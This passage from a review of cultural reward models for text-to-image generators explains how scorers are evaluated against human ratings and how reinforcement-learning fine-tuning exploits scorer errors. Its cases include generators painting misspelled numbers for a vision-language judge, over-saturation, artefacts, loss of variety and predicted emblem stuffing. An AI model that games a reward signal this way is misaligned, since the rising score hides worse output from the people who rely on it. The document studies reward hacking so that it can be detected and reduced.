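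Pairwise accuracy counts a pair as correct whether the two scores are far apart or nearly equal. The Pearson correlation also takes account of how high each score is. It is 1 if the scorer's numbers rise in a straight line with people's, and 0 if there is no such relationship. The new scorer's correlation of 0.53 is only moderate, which may seem odd for a scorer that ranks 83% of pairs correctly. An invented example shows how the two results can occur together:

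| Prompt | People's scores for two pictures | Scorer's scores |
|---|---|---|
| German church | 5 and 4 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| Taiko drummers | 4 and 2 | 1.3 and 0.5 |
| Feijoada | 3 and 1 | 1.1 and 0.6 |

This scorer ranks all three pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 100%, but the correlation across the six pictures is only 0.55, mainly because its scores aren't comparable between prompts. People gave one of the church pictures a 5, yet the scorer rates it below a picture of feijoada that people gave a 3.

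Kendall's correlation is the share of all possible pairs of pictures that the scorer orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. If Chang and Chen calculated it across all their test pictures, a value of 0.375 means that their scorer ordered about 69% of pairs correctly, leaving out ties. For pairs from the same prompt, it ordered 83% correctly. VQAScore's 0.363 corresponds to about 68%, so the new scorer's lead almost disappears when pictures from different prompts are compared.

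That weakness matters for a filter with a fixed threshold, but less for group-based training, where pictures are compared only with others from the same prompt. The most useful figure for training would therefore be a correlation calculated separately for each prompt, which Chang and Chen do not report.

Disagreement between people also limits the correlation, but probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall. Nayak and colleagues report a correlation of 0.42 between human raters for the overall score. If that figure compares single raters, a perfect scorer could reach a correlation of about 0.83 with the average of three raters, which is considerably more reliable than one rater's score. The new scorer's correlation is well below that, even though its test left out the closest cases.

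Nayak and colleagues also tested seven automatic measures on their pictures, and all of them correlated weakly with people's ratings. These are rank correlations, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.53. For alignment with the prompt, UnifiedReward had the highest correlation at 0.31 and VIEScore had 0.30, compared with 0.38 between people's own ratings. For the overall score, VIEScore was highest at 0.31, compared with 0.42 between people's own ratings.

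The measures that did worse had recognisable limitations. TIFA writes questions about the prompt and checks the picture for the right answers, so it considers only expectations stated in the prompt. HPSv2 was trained on people's general preferences between pictures but did poorly on the overall score, perhaps because its training data lacked variety in people and prompts. DeQA is designed specifically to judge image quality, but its scores had a correlation of about zero with people's quality ratings.

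On alignment, the best measures' agreement with people was fairly close to people's agreement with each other, but that is a low standard. Averaging several people's ratings removes some of their mistakes, whereas a scorer repeats the same mistake whenever the same feature appears.

### Scoring the parts of a picture separately

A scorer may match people's ratings more closely if it checks for missing, wrong and exaggerated details separately. *Culture in Action*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, tests this on pictures of social activities such as meals, dances and funerals. Its method needs no human ratings for training.

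First, two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, list details that people would expect to see for an activity in a given country. The lists cover the background, clothes, objects, actions and the arrangement of the scene. GPT-4o then removes duplicates and errors. A vision-language model describes the generated picture, and a program compares its description with the list, counting two details as a match if their wording is similar enough in meaning. In simplified form, the measures are:

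alignment = expected details that the picture shows / all expected details

hallucination = details in the picture that match nothing on the list / all details in the picture

exaggeration = how much more strongly the picture matches a stereotype than real photographs do

faithfulness = (alignment + (1 − hallucination) + (1 − exaggeration)) / 3

For the exaggeration score, a language model generates stereotypes for each country, such as minarets in every scene for Iran. The program uses VQAScore to measure how strongly the picture matches each stereotype, subtracts the average score for real photographs, and keeps the largest difference.

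If a picture of an Iranian family meal shows four of ten expected details, its alignment is 0.4. Its hallucination score is 0.5 if four of the eight details it shows are not on the list of expected details. Faithfulness is the average of alignment and the other two scores, each subtracted from 1, so with an exaggeration score of 0.07 it is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.93) / 3, or 0.61.

To test the method, the researchers asked people from 11 countries to rate how well pictures showed an activity in their own country. Two people rated each picture. The table gives the rank correlation between several measures and these ratings. InternVL3 is the vision-language model that described the pictures.

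| Measure | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| VQAScore | 0.14 |
| PickScore | 0.15 |
| InternVL3, asked directly to rate the picture | 0.20 |
| Alignment alone | 0.41 |
| Alignment and hallucination | 0.44 |
| Alignment, hallucination and exaggeration | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0.48 |
| One person with another | 0.58 |

*Culture in Action* reports a correlation "27% higher" than that of its baselines, which refers to the difference of 0.27 between the full method and InternVL3 asked directly. Most of that gain came from the alignment measure. Adding hallucination and exaggeration seemed to help much less, raising the correlation by a further 0.06. With Qwen2.5-VL in place of InternVL3, adding hallucination made no difference and exaggeration added 0.03.

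The alignment measure may do well mainly because of the models that write the lists. InternVL3 only has to describe the pictures, while GPT-4o and Gemini supply the cultural knowledge. GPT-4o did just as well when the researchers asked it to rate the pictures directly. The method's clearer advantage is that developers can see which details it marked as missing or excessive.

The lists have gaps and errors. Raters marked about 90% of the listed details as correct, and 26 of 378 raters reported that something was missing. Many Iranian families eat at a table, but if the list mentions only meals on a cloth on the floor, a picture of a family at a table loses points under both alignment and hallucination.

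### New countries and new generators

Chang and Chen's test does not show how well their scorer handles cultures it wasn't trained on, because the training and test data cover the same ten countries and five areas of life. They also don't report accuracy by country, so the scorer could be no better than VQAScore for one of the countries despite its overall accuracy of 83%. Separate figures for countries such as Iran or Poland would each have a margin of error of about ten points, because each country would have only about 55 of the 545 test pairs.

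Evidence from other scorers is mixed. In *Culture in Action*, the full method's correlation with people's judgements was 0.47 for the Global North, the researchers' group of wealthier countries, and 0.46 for the Global South. GPT-4o's correlations were 0.46 and 0.49. Both scorers worked about equally well for the two groups, even though the generators drew Northern countries more faithfully.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of text, found larger differences between cultures. In its benchmark, CARB, a reward model must pick the one culturally suitable answer out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The benchmark covers ten cultures, each with its own language. The best model picked correctly 83% of the time in German, about 72% in English and Spanish, and 70% in Arabic, so its accuracy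 was not uniformly high for Western cultures. Across the models tested, languages with more training data generally had higher and more consistent results.

New generators may be a greater problem than new countries. *Culture in Action* also gives the correlations separately for pictures from three generators:

| Measure | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
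| InternVL3, asked directly | 0.38 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Alignment measure | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| One person with another | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Qwen-Image was the most faithful of the three generators by the researchers' own measures, and people agreed with each other least about its pictures. A better generator probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, so raters have to judge finer differences. CLIPScore and InternVL3 tended to give Qwen-Image's pictures higher scores when people rated them lower. Each generator contributed at most about 130 pictures on average, so InternVL3's −0.14 could easily be chance, but the fall is large in every row except the alignment measure's.

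A similar shift would occur if the scorer were used to train an image generator. If training removes the most obvious faults, the remaining pictures will differ in subtler ways, and the scorer's earlier accuracy will be a poor guide to how well it ranks them.

Comparing pictures from only one generator at a time prevents a scorer from gaining by recognising the generator. When the researchers did this, GPT-4o's average correlation fell from 0.48 to 0.43 and InternVL3's from 0.20 to 0.13, while the correlation between people fell from 0.58 to 0.55. Differences between generators therefore seem to have contributed a little to the combined results. Neither model had been trained on pictures from the generators in the test, and a scorer that had been could benefit more from these differences.

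### When groups of people disagree

All these tests treat people's answers as the standard, but for some pictures the right answer depends on whom researchers ask. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) collected 626 such cases. For instance, convenience-store food suggests low quality in the United States but can mean a fresh, reliable meal in mainland China. Half the pictures showed American food, clothes and buildings, and half showed Chinese ones. Five American and five Chinese raters each answered a question about every picture on a scale from 1 to 5.

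Raters within each group agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. But the two groups' ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by an average of 1.77 points. Both groups recognised which culture each picture showed, so their disagreement was over how to judge the pictures. The average of all ten raters' scores would not reflect either group's opinion.

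Lee and colleagues then had six vision-language models rate the pictures. The models rarely gave a 1 or a 2. Even for pictures that the Americans had rated 1 or 2, only 10% to 24% of the models' ratings were that low.

On Chinese pictures, the models' ratings differed from the Chinese raters' by 0.94 points on average and from the Americans' by 1.83. On American pictures, they differed from the Americans' ratings by 0.87 points and from the Chinese raters' by 1.10. Much of this pattern is probably due to the models' leniency rather than to their adopting the view of whichever culture a picture shows. The models' average ratings for the two sets of pictures differed by only 0.16 points, whereas each group of raters gave higher ratings to pictures of its own culture. A model that rates nearly everything favourably will agree more with the group that gives the higher ratings.

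Five of the six models remained closer to the Chinese raters on Chinese pictures even when Lee and colleagues told them to answer as an American. Showing the models five rated examples made them lean slightly further toward the Chinese raters, even if Americans had supplied the ratings. The nationality of a model's developer made a difference of only about 0.1 points.

The lean towards Chinese raters may not appear with ordinary pictures, because the researchers chose cases where the groups disagreed. The rater groups were also small, and everyone in them knew both cultures well. A smaller test with 30 pairs of real photographs found the same pattern, but weaker.

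A scorer trained on pairs wouldn't have quite the same difficulty, since it has no fixed scale and so no low ratings to avoid. The choice of reference group still matters. An accuracy of 83% for a mixed group of raters could be an average that hides 90% for one half and 76% for the other. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend reporting agreement with each group separately.

Telling a judge to take a culture's perspective can also affect which harms it notices. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) found that judges told to take the relevant region's perspective rated culture-specific harm 0.82 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, than a judge given no cultural instructions. Both kinds of judge gave similar ratings to harm that people anywhere would recognise.

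### Right answers for the wrong reasons

VIEScore explains each rating it gives, so researchers can check whether the explanation mentions the faults that people noticed. Nayak and colleagues took images in which at least two human raters had described a mistake. Four language models then rated, from 1 to 5, how well VIEScore's explanations matched the raters' comments, and the researchers checked 100 of these ratings themselves. The average was 2.19, so the explanations only partly matched the comments.

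The researchers then gave VIEScore the instructions they had written for human raters, which explain explicit and implicit expectations. The match between explanations rose to 2.37, and the correlation with people's alignment ratings rose from 0.30 to 0.32, but most of the gap remained. However, a model's written explanation may not reflect how it arrived at its rating, so a poor explanation doesn't prove that the rating depends on the wrong features.

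Chang and Chen's scorer gives no explanation, so its output doesn't show whether the criticised picture of taiko drummers scored lower because of the drumsticks or because of something else, such as the lighting.

Another way to check whether a scorer favours pictures for the wrong reasons is to see which features go with higher scores. In *Culture in Action*, people considered exaggerated pictures less faithful, but general measures of how well a picture matches its text tended to score them higher. More minarets, for example, may make a picture match the word "Iran" more closely, even if they make the scene less believable to Iranians. A scorer trained on cultural judgements might avoid this mistake, but nobody has published a test of whether Chang and Chen's model does.

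The most direct test is to change one feature and keep the rest. Zhang and colleagues did this with text, using 100 answers each for Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture. In one version they replaced the central cultural concept but kept explicit labels such as the name of the culture. In others they removed the labels, changed the language or rephrased the answer. A good scorer's score should change a lot when the concept changes and barely change after the other edits.

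Of the ten reward models examined this way, the three that did best on CARB behaved as they should. The other seven reacted more to changes in labels, language or wording than to changes in the cultural content. Such a model can still pick many correct answers when these surface features happen to accompany the right content. Training a language model on its scores could teach the language model to add the labels without improving the content.

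Researchers could make two edited copies of a wedding picture, one with only the sacred fire replaced by a fountain and the other with only the lighting changed. If the lighting change moved the score more, the scorer would be relying on the wrong feature. Researchers couldn't detect this from pairwise accuracy on existing pictures, because pictures from different generators differ in many ways.

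### Whether a better benchmark score means a better tuned model

Zhang and colleagues also found good evidence that CARB scores help predict how well a reward model works in training. They used 17 reward models to tune copies of the same language model with GRPO, then tested the tuned models on three sets of multilingual cultural tasks. The reward models' accuracy on CARB accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the results, compared with less than 10% for their accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark of general abilities.

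They found a similar pattern without any tuning when they had 20 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers from a language model. The reward models with higher CARB scores generally chose better answers. A developer choosing a reward model for cultural training should therefore take its results on a cultural benchmark seriously.

This is compatible with the finding about surface cues. The reward models that relied on labels and wording also did worse on CARB, so choosing by benchmark score tends to avoid the worst of them. But the correlation only compares reward models with one another, so it doesn't show that the best one is free of shortcuts, or that its score would stay reliable if training ran much longer or without a KL penalty.

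The correlation may also be somewhat too high, because GPT-4o rated the tuned models' answers on two of the three task sets. Any preference it shares with the better reward models would make those reward models look more effective. The relationship also held on the third set, where a program can check the answers, so this is a smaller concern.

A reward model that simply preferred the writing of stronger models would also gain some accuracy on CARB. Strong language models wrote all the correct answers using suitable cultural information, while the wrong answers came from a pool of 24 models of varying ability, given information about the wrong culture. That preference might even help in text, where stronger models usually give better answers in other respects too.

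A scorer's preference for one generator's pictures is less useful in image training than in text training, because all the pictures in a group come from the generator being tuned. A scorer could gain several points on Chang and Chen's test by recognising pictures from GPT-Image, yet be no better at choosing between two pictures from FLUX.1-dev. Benchmark scores could therefore be a weaker guide to the quality of tuned models for images than for text. Nobody has yet tested this by tuning a generator with several cultural scorers.

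## How training exploits errors in the score

A scorer can rank most existing pictures correctly and still be a poor target for training, because training changes the pictures it scores. High-scoring pictures become more common, whether they are good or overrated.

### Why the highest scores contain the most error

Each score is the picture's quality plus some error. Suppose quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For pictures that score 2 points above average, 1 of those points then comes from quality and 1 from error, on average. So a reward model can be right on average across all pictures and still overrate the ones with the highest scores.

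As training succeeds, error makes up a larger share of the differences in score. Once nearly every picture of a Hindu wedding includes a fire and a priest, the pictures differ less in real quality. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.5 while that of the error stays at 1, quality accounts for only a fifth of any lead in the score.

Training can also lead the generator to make pictures unlike any that raters have seen. Chang and Chen's training pictures probably include no bride and groom under forty garlands, so their scorer could rate such a picture far too high or far too low. A score that is too low does limited damage because training moves the generator away from the picture, but a score that is too high moves it towards the picture.

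Training can exploit errors so rare that a test is likely to miss them. If the scorer overrates a feature that appears in one picture out of 10,000, a test on 1,000 pictures has only about a 10% chance of including that feature. The hypothetical training run used earlier to estimate the cost of human ratings generates 512,000 pictures. About 50 of them would have the feature at the original rate, and more would have it once training began to favour it.

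### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers use a KL penalty to limit how far the generator moves, and a formula shows how much protection it gives. With the penalty, training maximises the average of this quantity over the pictures that the tuned generator makes:

s − β ln(p / p₀)

Here s is a picture's score, p is the probability that the tuned generator makes the picture, p₀ is the same probability for the original generator, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of ln(p / p₀) is the KL divergence, which is zero if the two generators have the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities become more different.

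At the maximum, the quantity must be the same for every picture. If it were higher for one picture than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise the average. Solving for p gives:

p = p₀ × e^(s/β) / Z

For each prompt, Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this standard result to image generators and point out that lowering β turns small differences in score into very large differences in probability.

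In an invented example, a generator is given an everyday prompt, "a family eating breakfast in Poland", and 10% of its pictures are loaded with national emblems such as flags on the wall, eagles on the plates and folk costumes at the table. The scorer gives these pictures 1 point more than the rest. At a β of 0.5, the formula multiplies their weight by e², or about 7.4, so their share becomes 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.9), or 45%.

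| β | Weight of emblem pictures multiplied by | Their share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned generator | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 94% |

The formula depends only on the original probabilities and the scores, so it gives the same shares whether Polish people prefer the emblems or the scorer overrates them.

Picking the best of 16 pictures would return emblems about 81% of the time, the same as for a sacred fire that appears in one picture out of ten. But picking the best of 16 can make a picture at most 16 times as likely as before, whereas training has no such limit. If one picture in 10,000 scores 2 points above the others, picking the best of 16 returns such a picture about 0.16% of the time. For training with a β of 0.2, the formula gives 69%. A scoring error that almost never affects best-of-n sampling can therefore appear in most of a tuned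 generator's pictures.

Real training differs from the formula. Developers usually stop before reaching the optimum, which can reduce exploitation of the score's errors, but other differences increase it. For example, Flow-GRPO divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation. If a tenth of the pictures contain emblems, the standard deviation is 0.3, so the 1-point gap becomes about 3.3, and training initially favours emblems much more strongly than the table suggests for the same β.

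The penalty also acts only on pictures that the tuned generator still makes. According to *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, once training has made a varied but lower-scoring kind of picture very rare in the samples, little pushes the generator back towards it. The generator could then end up with less variety than the formula predicts.

Developers also cannot choose one safe value of the penalty β for every model. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion on the same scorer. The larger version produced good pictures with β set to 10, but the smaller one broke down at that setting and did best at 0.1.

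### When the scorer is right about the majority

The same formula can remove variety from pictures even if the scorer makes no mistakes. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1 point means 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring picture and 27% prefer the other. Suppose a scorer trained on individual choices correctly scores two kinds of picture of an Iranian family meal 1 point apart, one with the food on a cloth on the floor and one with the family at a table. The original generator draws each kind half the time.

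At a β of 1, the tuned generator draws the cloth in 73% of its pictures, which happens to match the share of people who preferred it. At 0.5 it draws the cloth in 88%, and at 0.2 in over 99%, so the table almost disappears even though more than a quarter of people preferred it and nobody called it wrong. Better labels would not prevent this, because the measured preference of 73% was already correct.

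Matching the 73% might not be right either. People may choose the cloth because it looks more traditional, even though most of them eat at a table. The scorer learns which of two pictures people prefer, and that preference can differ a lot from how common each custom is.

Like an average rating, the 73% doesn't show who disagrees. If the other 27% are people from particular cities or social classes who eat at a table themselves, training removes their way of life from the pictures.

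### Scores that rose while the pictures got worse

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) introduced DDPO and recorded one of the earliest cases of an image generator exploiting its scorer. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each picture, and a program rewarded descriptions close in meaning to the prompt.

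The generator began to write something like the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One picture had "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. LLaVA treated the writing as evidence of the number, so a picture with the wrong count could earn a high reward. LLaVA already had this weakness, but testing it on ordinary pictures of turtles would probably have missed the problem, because those pictures rarely have captions painted on them.

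This can also happen when the scorer is not a neural network. In another experiment, Black and colleagues rewarded a generator for pictures with larger compressed files, and it eventually produced noise with nothing recognisable in it. A program measured file size exactly throughout, but file size has little to do with what anyone wants from a picture.

Some changes are harder to classify as failures. Black and colleagues also used LLaVA to train a generator on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which it had never drawn successfully. After training, it followed these prompts much more faithfully, but nearly all its pictures also began to look like cartoons or drawings, which the researchers had not asked for. They suggest that animals doing human activities mostly appear in cartoons in the original training data, or that LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily than photographs.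 If the second explanation is right, the generator learned the style from a quirk of LLaVA while also improving at the task.

Exploitation isn't always fast or severe. In a separate test without a KL penalty, Black and colleagues trained a generator using a preference scorer called ImageReward and checked the results with an independent aesthetic score. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score was falling by the time 25,000 pictures had been scored, but the pictures at 20,000 were still good. For the main comparisons, the researchers used the last version of each generator before they saw it deteriorate. This method works when the damage is obvious, but it is less useful for cultural errors, which developers from outside the culture may not notice.

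A habit can also spread beyond the prompts used in training. DDPO's effects carried over from 45 animals and three activities to other animals, household objects and new activities such as taking an exam. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), who introduced DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, likewise found that a style learned from the names of 45 animals appeared in pictures of unrelated subjects. After a longer training run on more prompts and several rewards, their generator sometimes drew elaborate pictures even when prompted for a simple style.

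Some researchers suspect that methods like DRaFT are more prone to exploitation because they use the scorer's gradients directly. But the turtle example came from DDPO, which doesn't use those gradients, so avoiding them is not enough to prevent exploitation.

**Checking one scorer with others.** Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tracked four scorers while training a generator on CLIP alone. CLIP and ICT mainly measure how well an image matches the prompt, while HPS and HP measure human preference. The first column of numbers shows how often each scorer picked the image that people preferred in existing datasets.

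| Scorer | Accuracy on human preferences | Change after 200 steps | Change after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (used for training) | 60.3% | +3.40% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 87.6% | +0.26% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 72.9% | −0.08% | −2.78% |
| HP | 88.5% | −0.05% | −4.38% |

During the first 200 steps, the CLIP score made almost half its final gain with almost no loss in the other scores. The preference scores fell later. The rise in ICT suggests that the pictures followed their prompts better, so this case is partly a trade-off between two goals and not purely a false gain. The four scorers use different scales, so a 4% fall in one cannot be compared directly with a 7% rise in another.

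Ba and colleagues suggest that scorers are easier to exploit when they predict human preferences poorly, and report that their later experiments support this. By their standard, CLIP is a weak scorer and HP is a strong one. Chang and Chen's 83% comes from a different and possibly easier test, so we can't use it to place their cultural scorer in either group.

### Each reward leaves its own mark

The January 2026 study *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* compares several kinds of reward on the same generator, Janus-Pro. HPS is the reward based on people's preferences. Grounding DINO, an object detector, rewards a picture if it detects the objects that the prompt names. ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model, checks whether the picture matches the prompt. The researchers trained the generator with each reward separately for up to about 3,000 steps, and also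 with HPS and Grounding DINO together.

Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and strong colours, and eventually unnatural, over-saturated pictures. Its scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. The detector and ORM produced plain, less varied and less realistic scenes with the requested object in the middle. Each reward raised the scores most closely related to it and lowered others. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours were still too strong.

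Every reward also allowed artefacts, which are visible errors such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs, or a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with artefacts for the same prompt. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of the pairs, which is close to chance. A widely used aesthetic scorer did so in only 42%, so it may slightly favour artefacts. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did in 149.

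When images with and without an artefact get the same score, training does not discourage the artefact, which may have some other advantage. For example, a second, misshapen racket could make it easier for a detector to find a racket. That would explain why the fault appeared with every reward, even though none was designed to encourage it.

The researchers' remedy, ArtifactReward, is an extra score for the absence of artefacts. They asked an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contained unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They left the model unchanged and used a program to rewrite the question repeatedly, based on about 200 example pictures and the model's mistakes on them, until the answers separated clean pictures from faulty ones better. The final question mentions irregular lighting,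 misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic effects. With this question, the model scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs.

Adding ArtifactReward to the other rewards made the tuned generator's pictures more realistic. The table shows results for the larger version of Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates pictures generated from prompts that require some knowledge of the world. For example, one prompt asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, and a correct picture shows mooncakes.

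| Training reward | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Training on HPS alone made pictures more attractive but less realistic, and they matched their prompts slightly less well, as one would expect from reward hacking. ArtifactReward more than reversed the loss of realism but lost some of the aesthetic gain. The evidence is less clear for the smaller version of Janus-Pro, where HPS alone raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45 and all the other rewards raised it too. A weak generator may have so much room for improvement that even a flawed reward helps overall.

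These benchmark scores come from AI judges, which may have blind spots of their own. ArtifactReward is also learned. It ranked 39 of the 202 pairs wrongly, and with longer training the image generator could learn to produce the kinds of artefacts that ArtifactReward misses.

The remedy also depended on the researchers recognising the artefacts in pictures from tuned generators, so that they could build a score to detect them. Far fewer people can recognise that a bride is wearing the sari of the wrong region than that a person should not have a bear's head, so a similar remedy for cultural errors would need people from the culture depicted to examine the tuned generator's pictures.

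### A flawed score or a flawed objective

Researchers disagree about whether better scorers would prevent reward hacking. Clark and colleagues saw their generators improve at first and then collapse into making very similar, high-scoring pictures. They took this as a sign of deficiencies in the reward. On this view, the remedy is to find where the score differs from what people want and correct it.

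Jena and colleagues argue that the collapse would happen with any reward, and prove it for training without a penalty. A generator's average score is a weighted average of the scores of the pictures it can make, so it can't exceed the highest of those scores, and equals it only if the generator always makes the picture with that score. For the four wedding pictures that scored 1.4, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.6, a generator that made each equally often would average 1.0. One that always made the first would average 1.4, and including any of the others would lower that.

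As β approaches zero, the KL formula gives the same result. It also shows that the collapse happens separately for each prompt, so a fully collapsed generator would still make different pictures for a wedding and a breakfast, but only one of each.

The proof assumes that the generator can produce any mixture of pictures, that training continues until no improvement is possible, and that one picture has the highest score. Real generators don't meet the first two conditions exactly, but Jena and colleagues still found a severe loss of variety when they trained only a small set of added weights with LoRA. The third condition matters more for the argument, because if several pictures tie for the highest score, any mixture of them scores equally well. The proof allows for ties but assumes that too few pictures tie to preserve real variety.

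The proof would therefore not apply to a scorer that gave every acceptable picture the same score. The generator could learn to avoid bad pictures while still varying the good ones. In practice, neural networks rarely give two pictures exactly the same score, and Flow-GRPO turns tiny differences within a group into full-sized advantages. Even with exact ties, nothing in the score would restore variety if it disappeared.

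Clark and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse in variety by applying dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to the aesthetic scorer during training. Even with a dropout rate of 95%, the generator lost its variety. Jena and colleagues explain that a randomly altered scorer is, on average, another fixed scorer with its own highest-scoring picture. Clark and colleagues also tried rewarding differences between the pictures in a batch. This made the pictures more varied but lowered their aesthetic scores and made some overly stylised.

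Part of the disagreement is over what "reward hacking" means. Jena and colleagues use the term mainly for the loss of variety, whereas the study of Janus-Pro uses it for any case in which the score rises while performance on the real goal falls. The misspelled number above the turtles resulted from a scorer's error, and a scorer that counted correctly would remove it. The Iranian family's table disappeared without an error about any single picture, because training maximised an average of single-picture scores, which gives no credit for variety across a set.

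So both sides are right about different failures, and a project that only improves its scorer will solve only the first. The second, loss of variety, has received less attention. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) observes that most work on these training methods concentrates on efficiency instead. Loss of variety may be the more serious failure for culture, because people within a culture differ in how they dress, eat and marry.

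### Likely failures with a cultural scorer

The four failures below are predictions, since no known study has tuned a generator on a cultural reward model. Researchers have observed parts of the mechanism behind each failure in other settings.

**Emblem stuffing.** The generator could learn to add flags, monuments, folk costumes and other symbols to ordinary scenes. These make the culture easy to identify, and *Culture in Action* found that general measures of how well an image matches its prompt tended to score exaggerated pictures higher. Prompts for everyday scenes may be especially vulnerable. Ba and colleagues argue that prompts differ in the highest score they allow, and that pushing them all towards the same target causes reward hacking on some. A Polish family's breakfast, for example, contains little that is specifically Polish, so once the food and the kitchen look right, adding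 emblems may be the easiest way left to raise the score.

The turtle example suggests a variant of this failure. A scorer built on a vision-language model can often read text in an image, so a banner with a festival's name might raise the score as much as an accurate picture of the festival.

This prediction is also open to doubt because Chang and Chen's scorer is instructed to penalise stereotypes, and some of the human ratings it learned from may have been lower for exaggerated pictures. If it learned to mark emblems down, training would remove them, possibly including flags that belong in a picture of a national holiday.

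Training with a cultural scorer could reduce each practice to one standard version. Researchers have repeatedly observed general image rewards reducing variety, and with a cultural scorer the surviving version would probably be the one most familiar to raters across the whole country. Suppose 20% of a generator's pictures of Indian brides show a Marathi sari, and the scorer correctly gives the more widely known style half a point more, meaning 62% of raters prefer it. At a β of 0.2, the share of Marathi saris falls to 2%. Each remaining picture could be accurate and acceptable, so scoring pictures one at a time would not reveal the loss.

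**Avoidance of sensitive subjects.** The nearest observed case comes from Clark and colleagues, who tuned a generator with a classifier that detects sexual and other unsafe content. The prompt "swimsuit" mostly produced pictures of people wearing swimsuits before tuning, and pictures of swimsuits laid flat afterwards. The researchers wanted safer pictures, so this was a success by their standard.

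An acceptability score could have a similar effect on subjects that people do want to see. A picture of a funeral rite can offend, for example by showing the wrong gesture, the wrong clothes or careless treatment of the body, while a picture of flowers and an empty room is unlikely to offend anyone. If the scorer rates the empty room higher on average, training will teach the generator to leave out the rite rather than show it properly.

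The design of Chang and Chen's scorer may encourage such omissions, because a missing object has no image patch to lower the score. Janus-Pro also learned to produce plain, object-centred scenes from the detector and ORM, which suggests that those rewards encourage omissions too. If a developer combined a cultural score with rewards like these, the images could lose their backgrounds, where the temple, the priest and other expected but unstated details often belong.

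**Cultures missing from the labels.** Chang and Chen's training data covers ten countries. If a developer also trains on prompts about Nepal, the scorer will still score the pictures, but no Nepali judgements will support those scores. Flow-GRPO would turn them into advantages as large as those for India, so the generator would change just as much based on much weaker evidence.

Leaving Nepal out of the training prompts wouldn't fully protect pictures of Nepal. If training on animals can change how a generator draws household objects, training on Indian weddings could plausibly change how it draws Nepali ones, perhaps by giving the bride Indian clothes. The KL penalty wouldn't directly prevent this, since the training program calculates it only on pictures made from the training prompts. The developer's own tests might miss the change too, as they would probably cover the same ten countries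 as the labels.

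## How reward models have changed who and what is shown

Nobody has measured how a cultural reward model affects the people in a generator's pictures. The closest evidence comes from general scorers, which are models trained to predict which pictures people prefer or find beautiful. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that these scorers give higher scores to certain faces, bodies and styles, and that optimising pictures for those scores can change who appears. Most of these results concern race, gender and looks, and few cover customs or dress.

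### Raters who preferred attractive faces

Bias can start with the human raters, before a reward model is trained. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank sets of four faces. They told participants that AI had generated every face, but two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by image quality and others by aesthetic preference. Afterwards, everyone rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

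The researchers compared only the two real photographs in each set because these should differ little in technical quality. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when the instructions mentioned only image quality. The tendency was stronger under the aesthetic instruction. If the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the ranking may have influenced the ratings.

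The researchers also used these rankings to simulate a leaderboard with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. When the generated faces were more attractive than the real ones, they finished 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning about two in three comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller.

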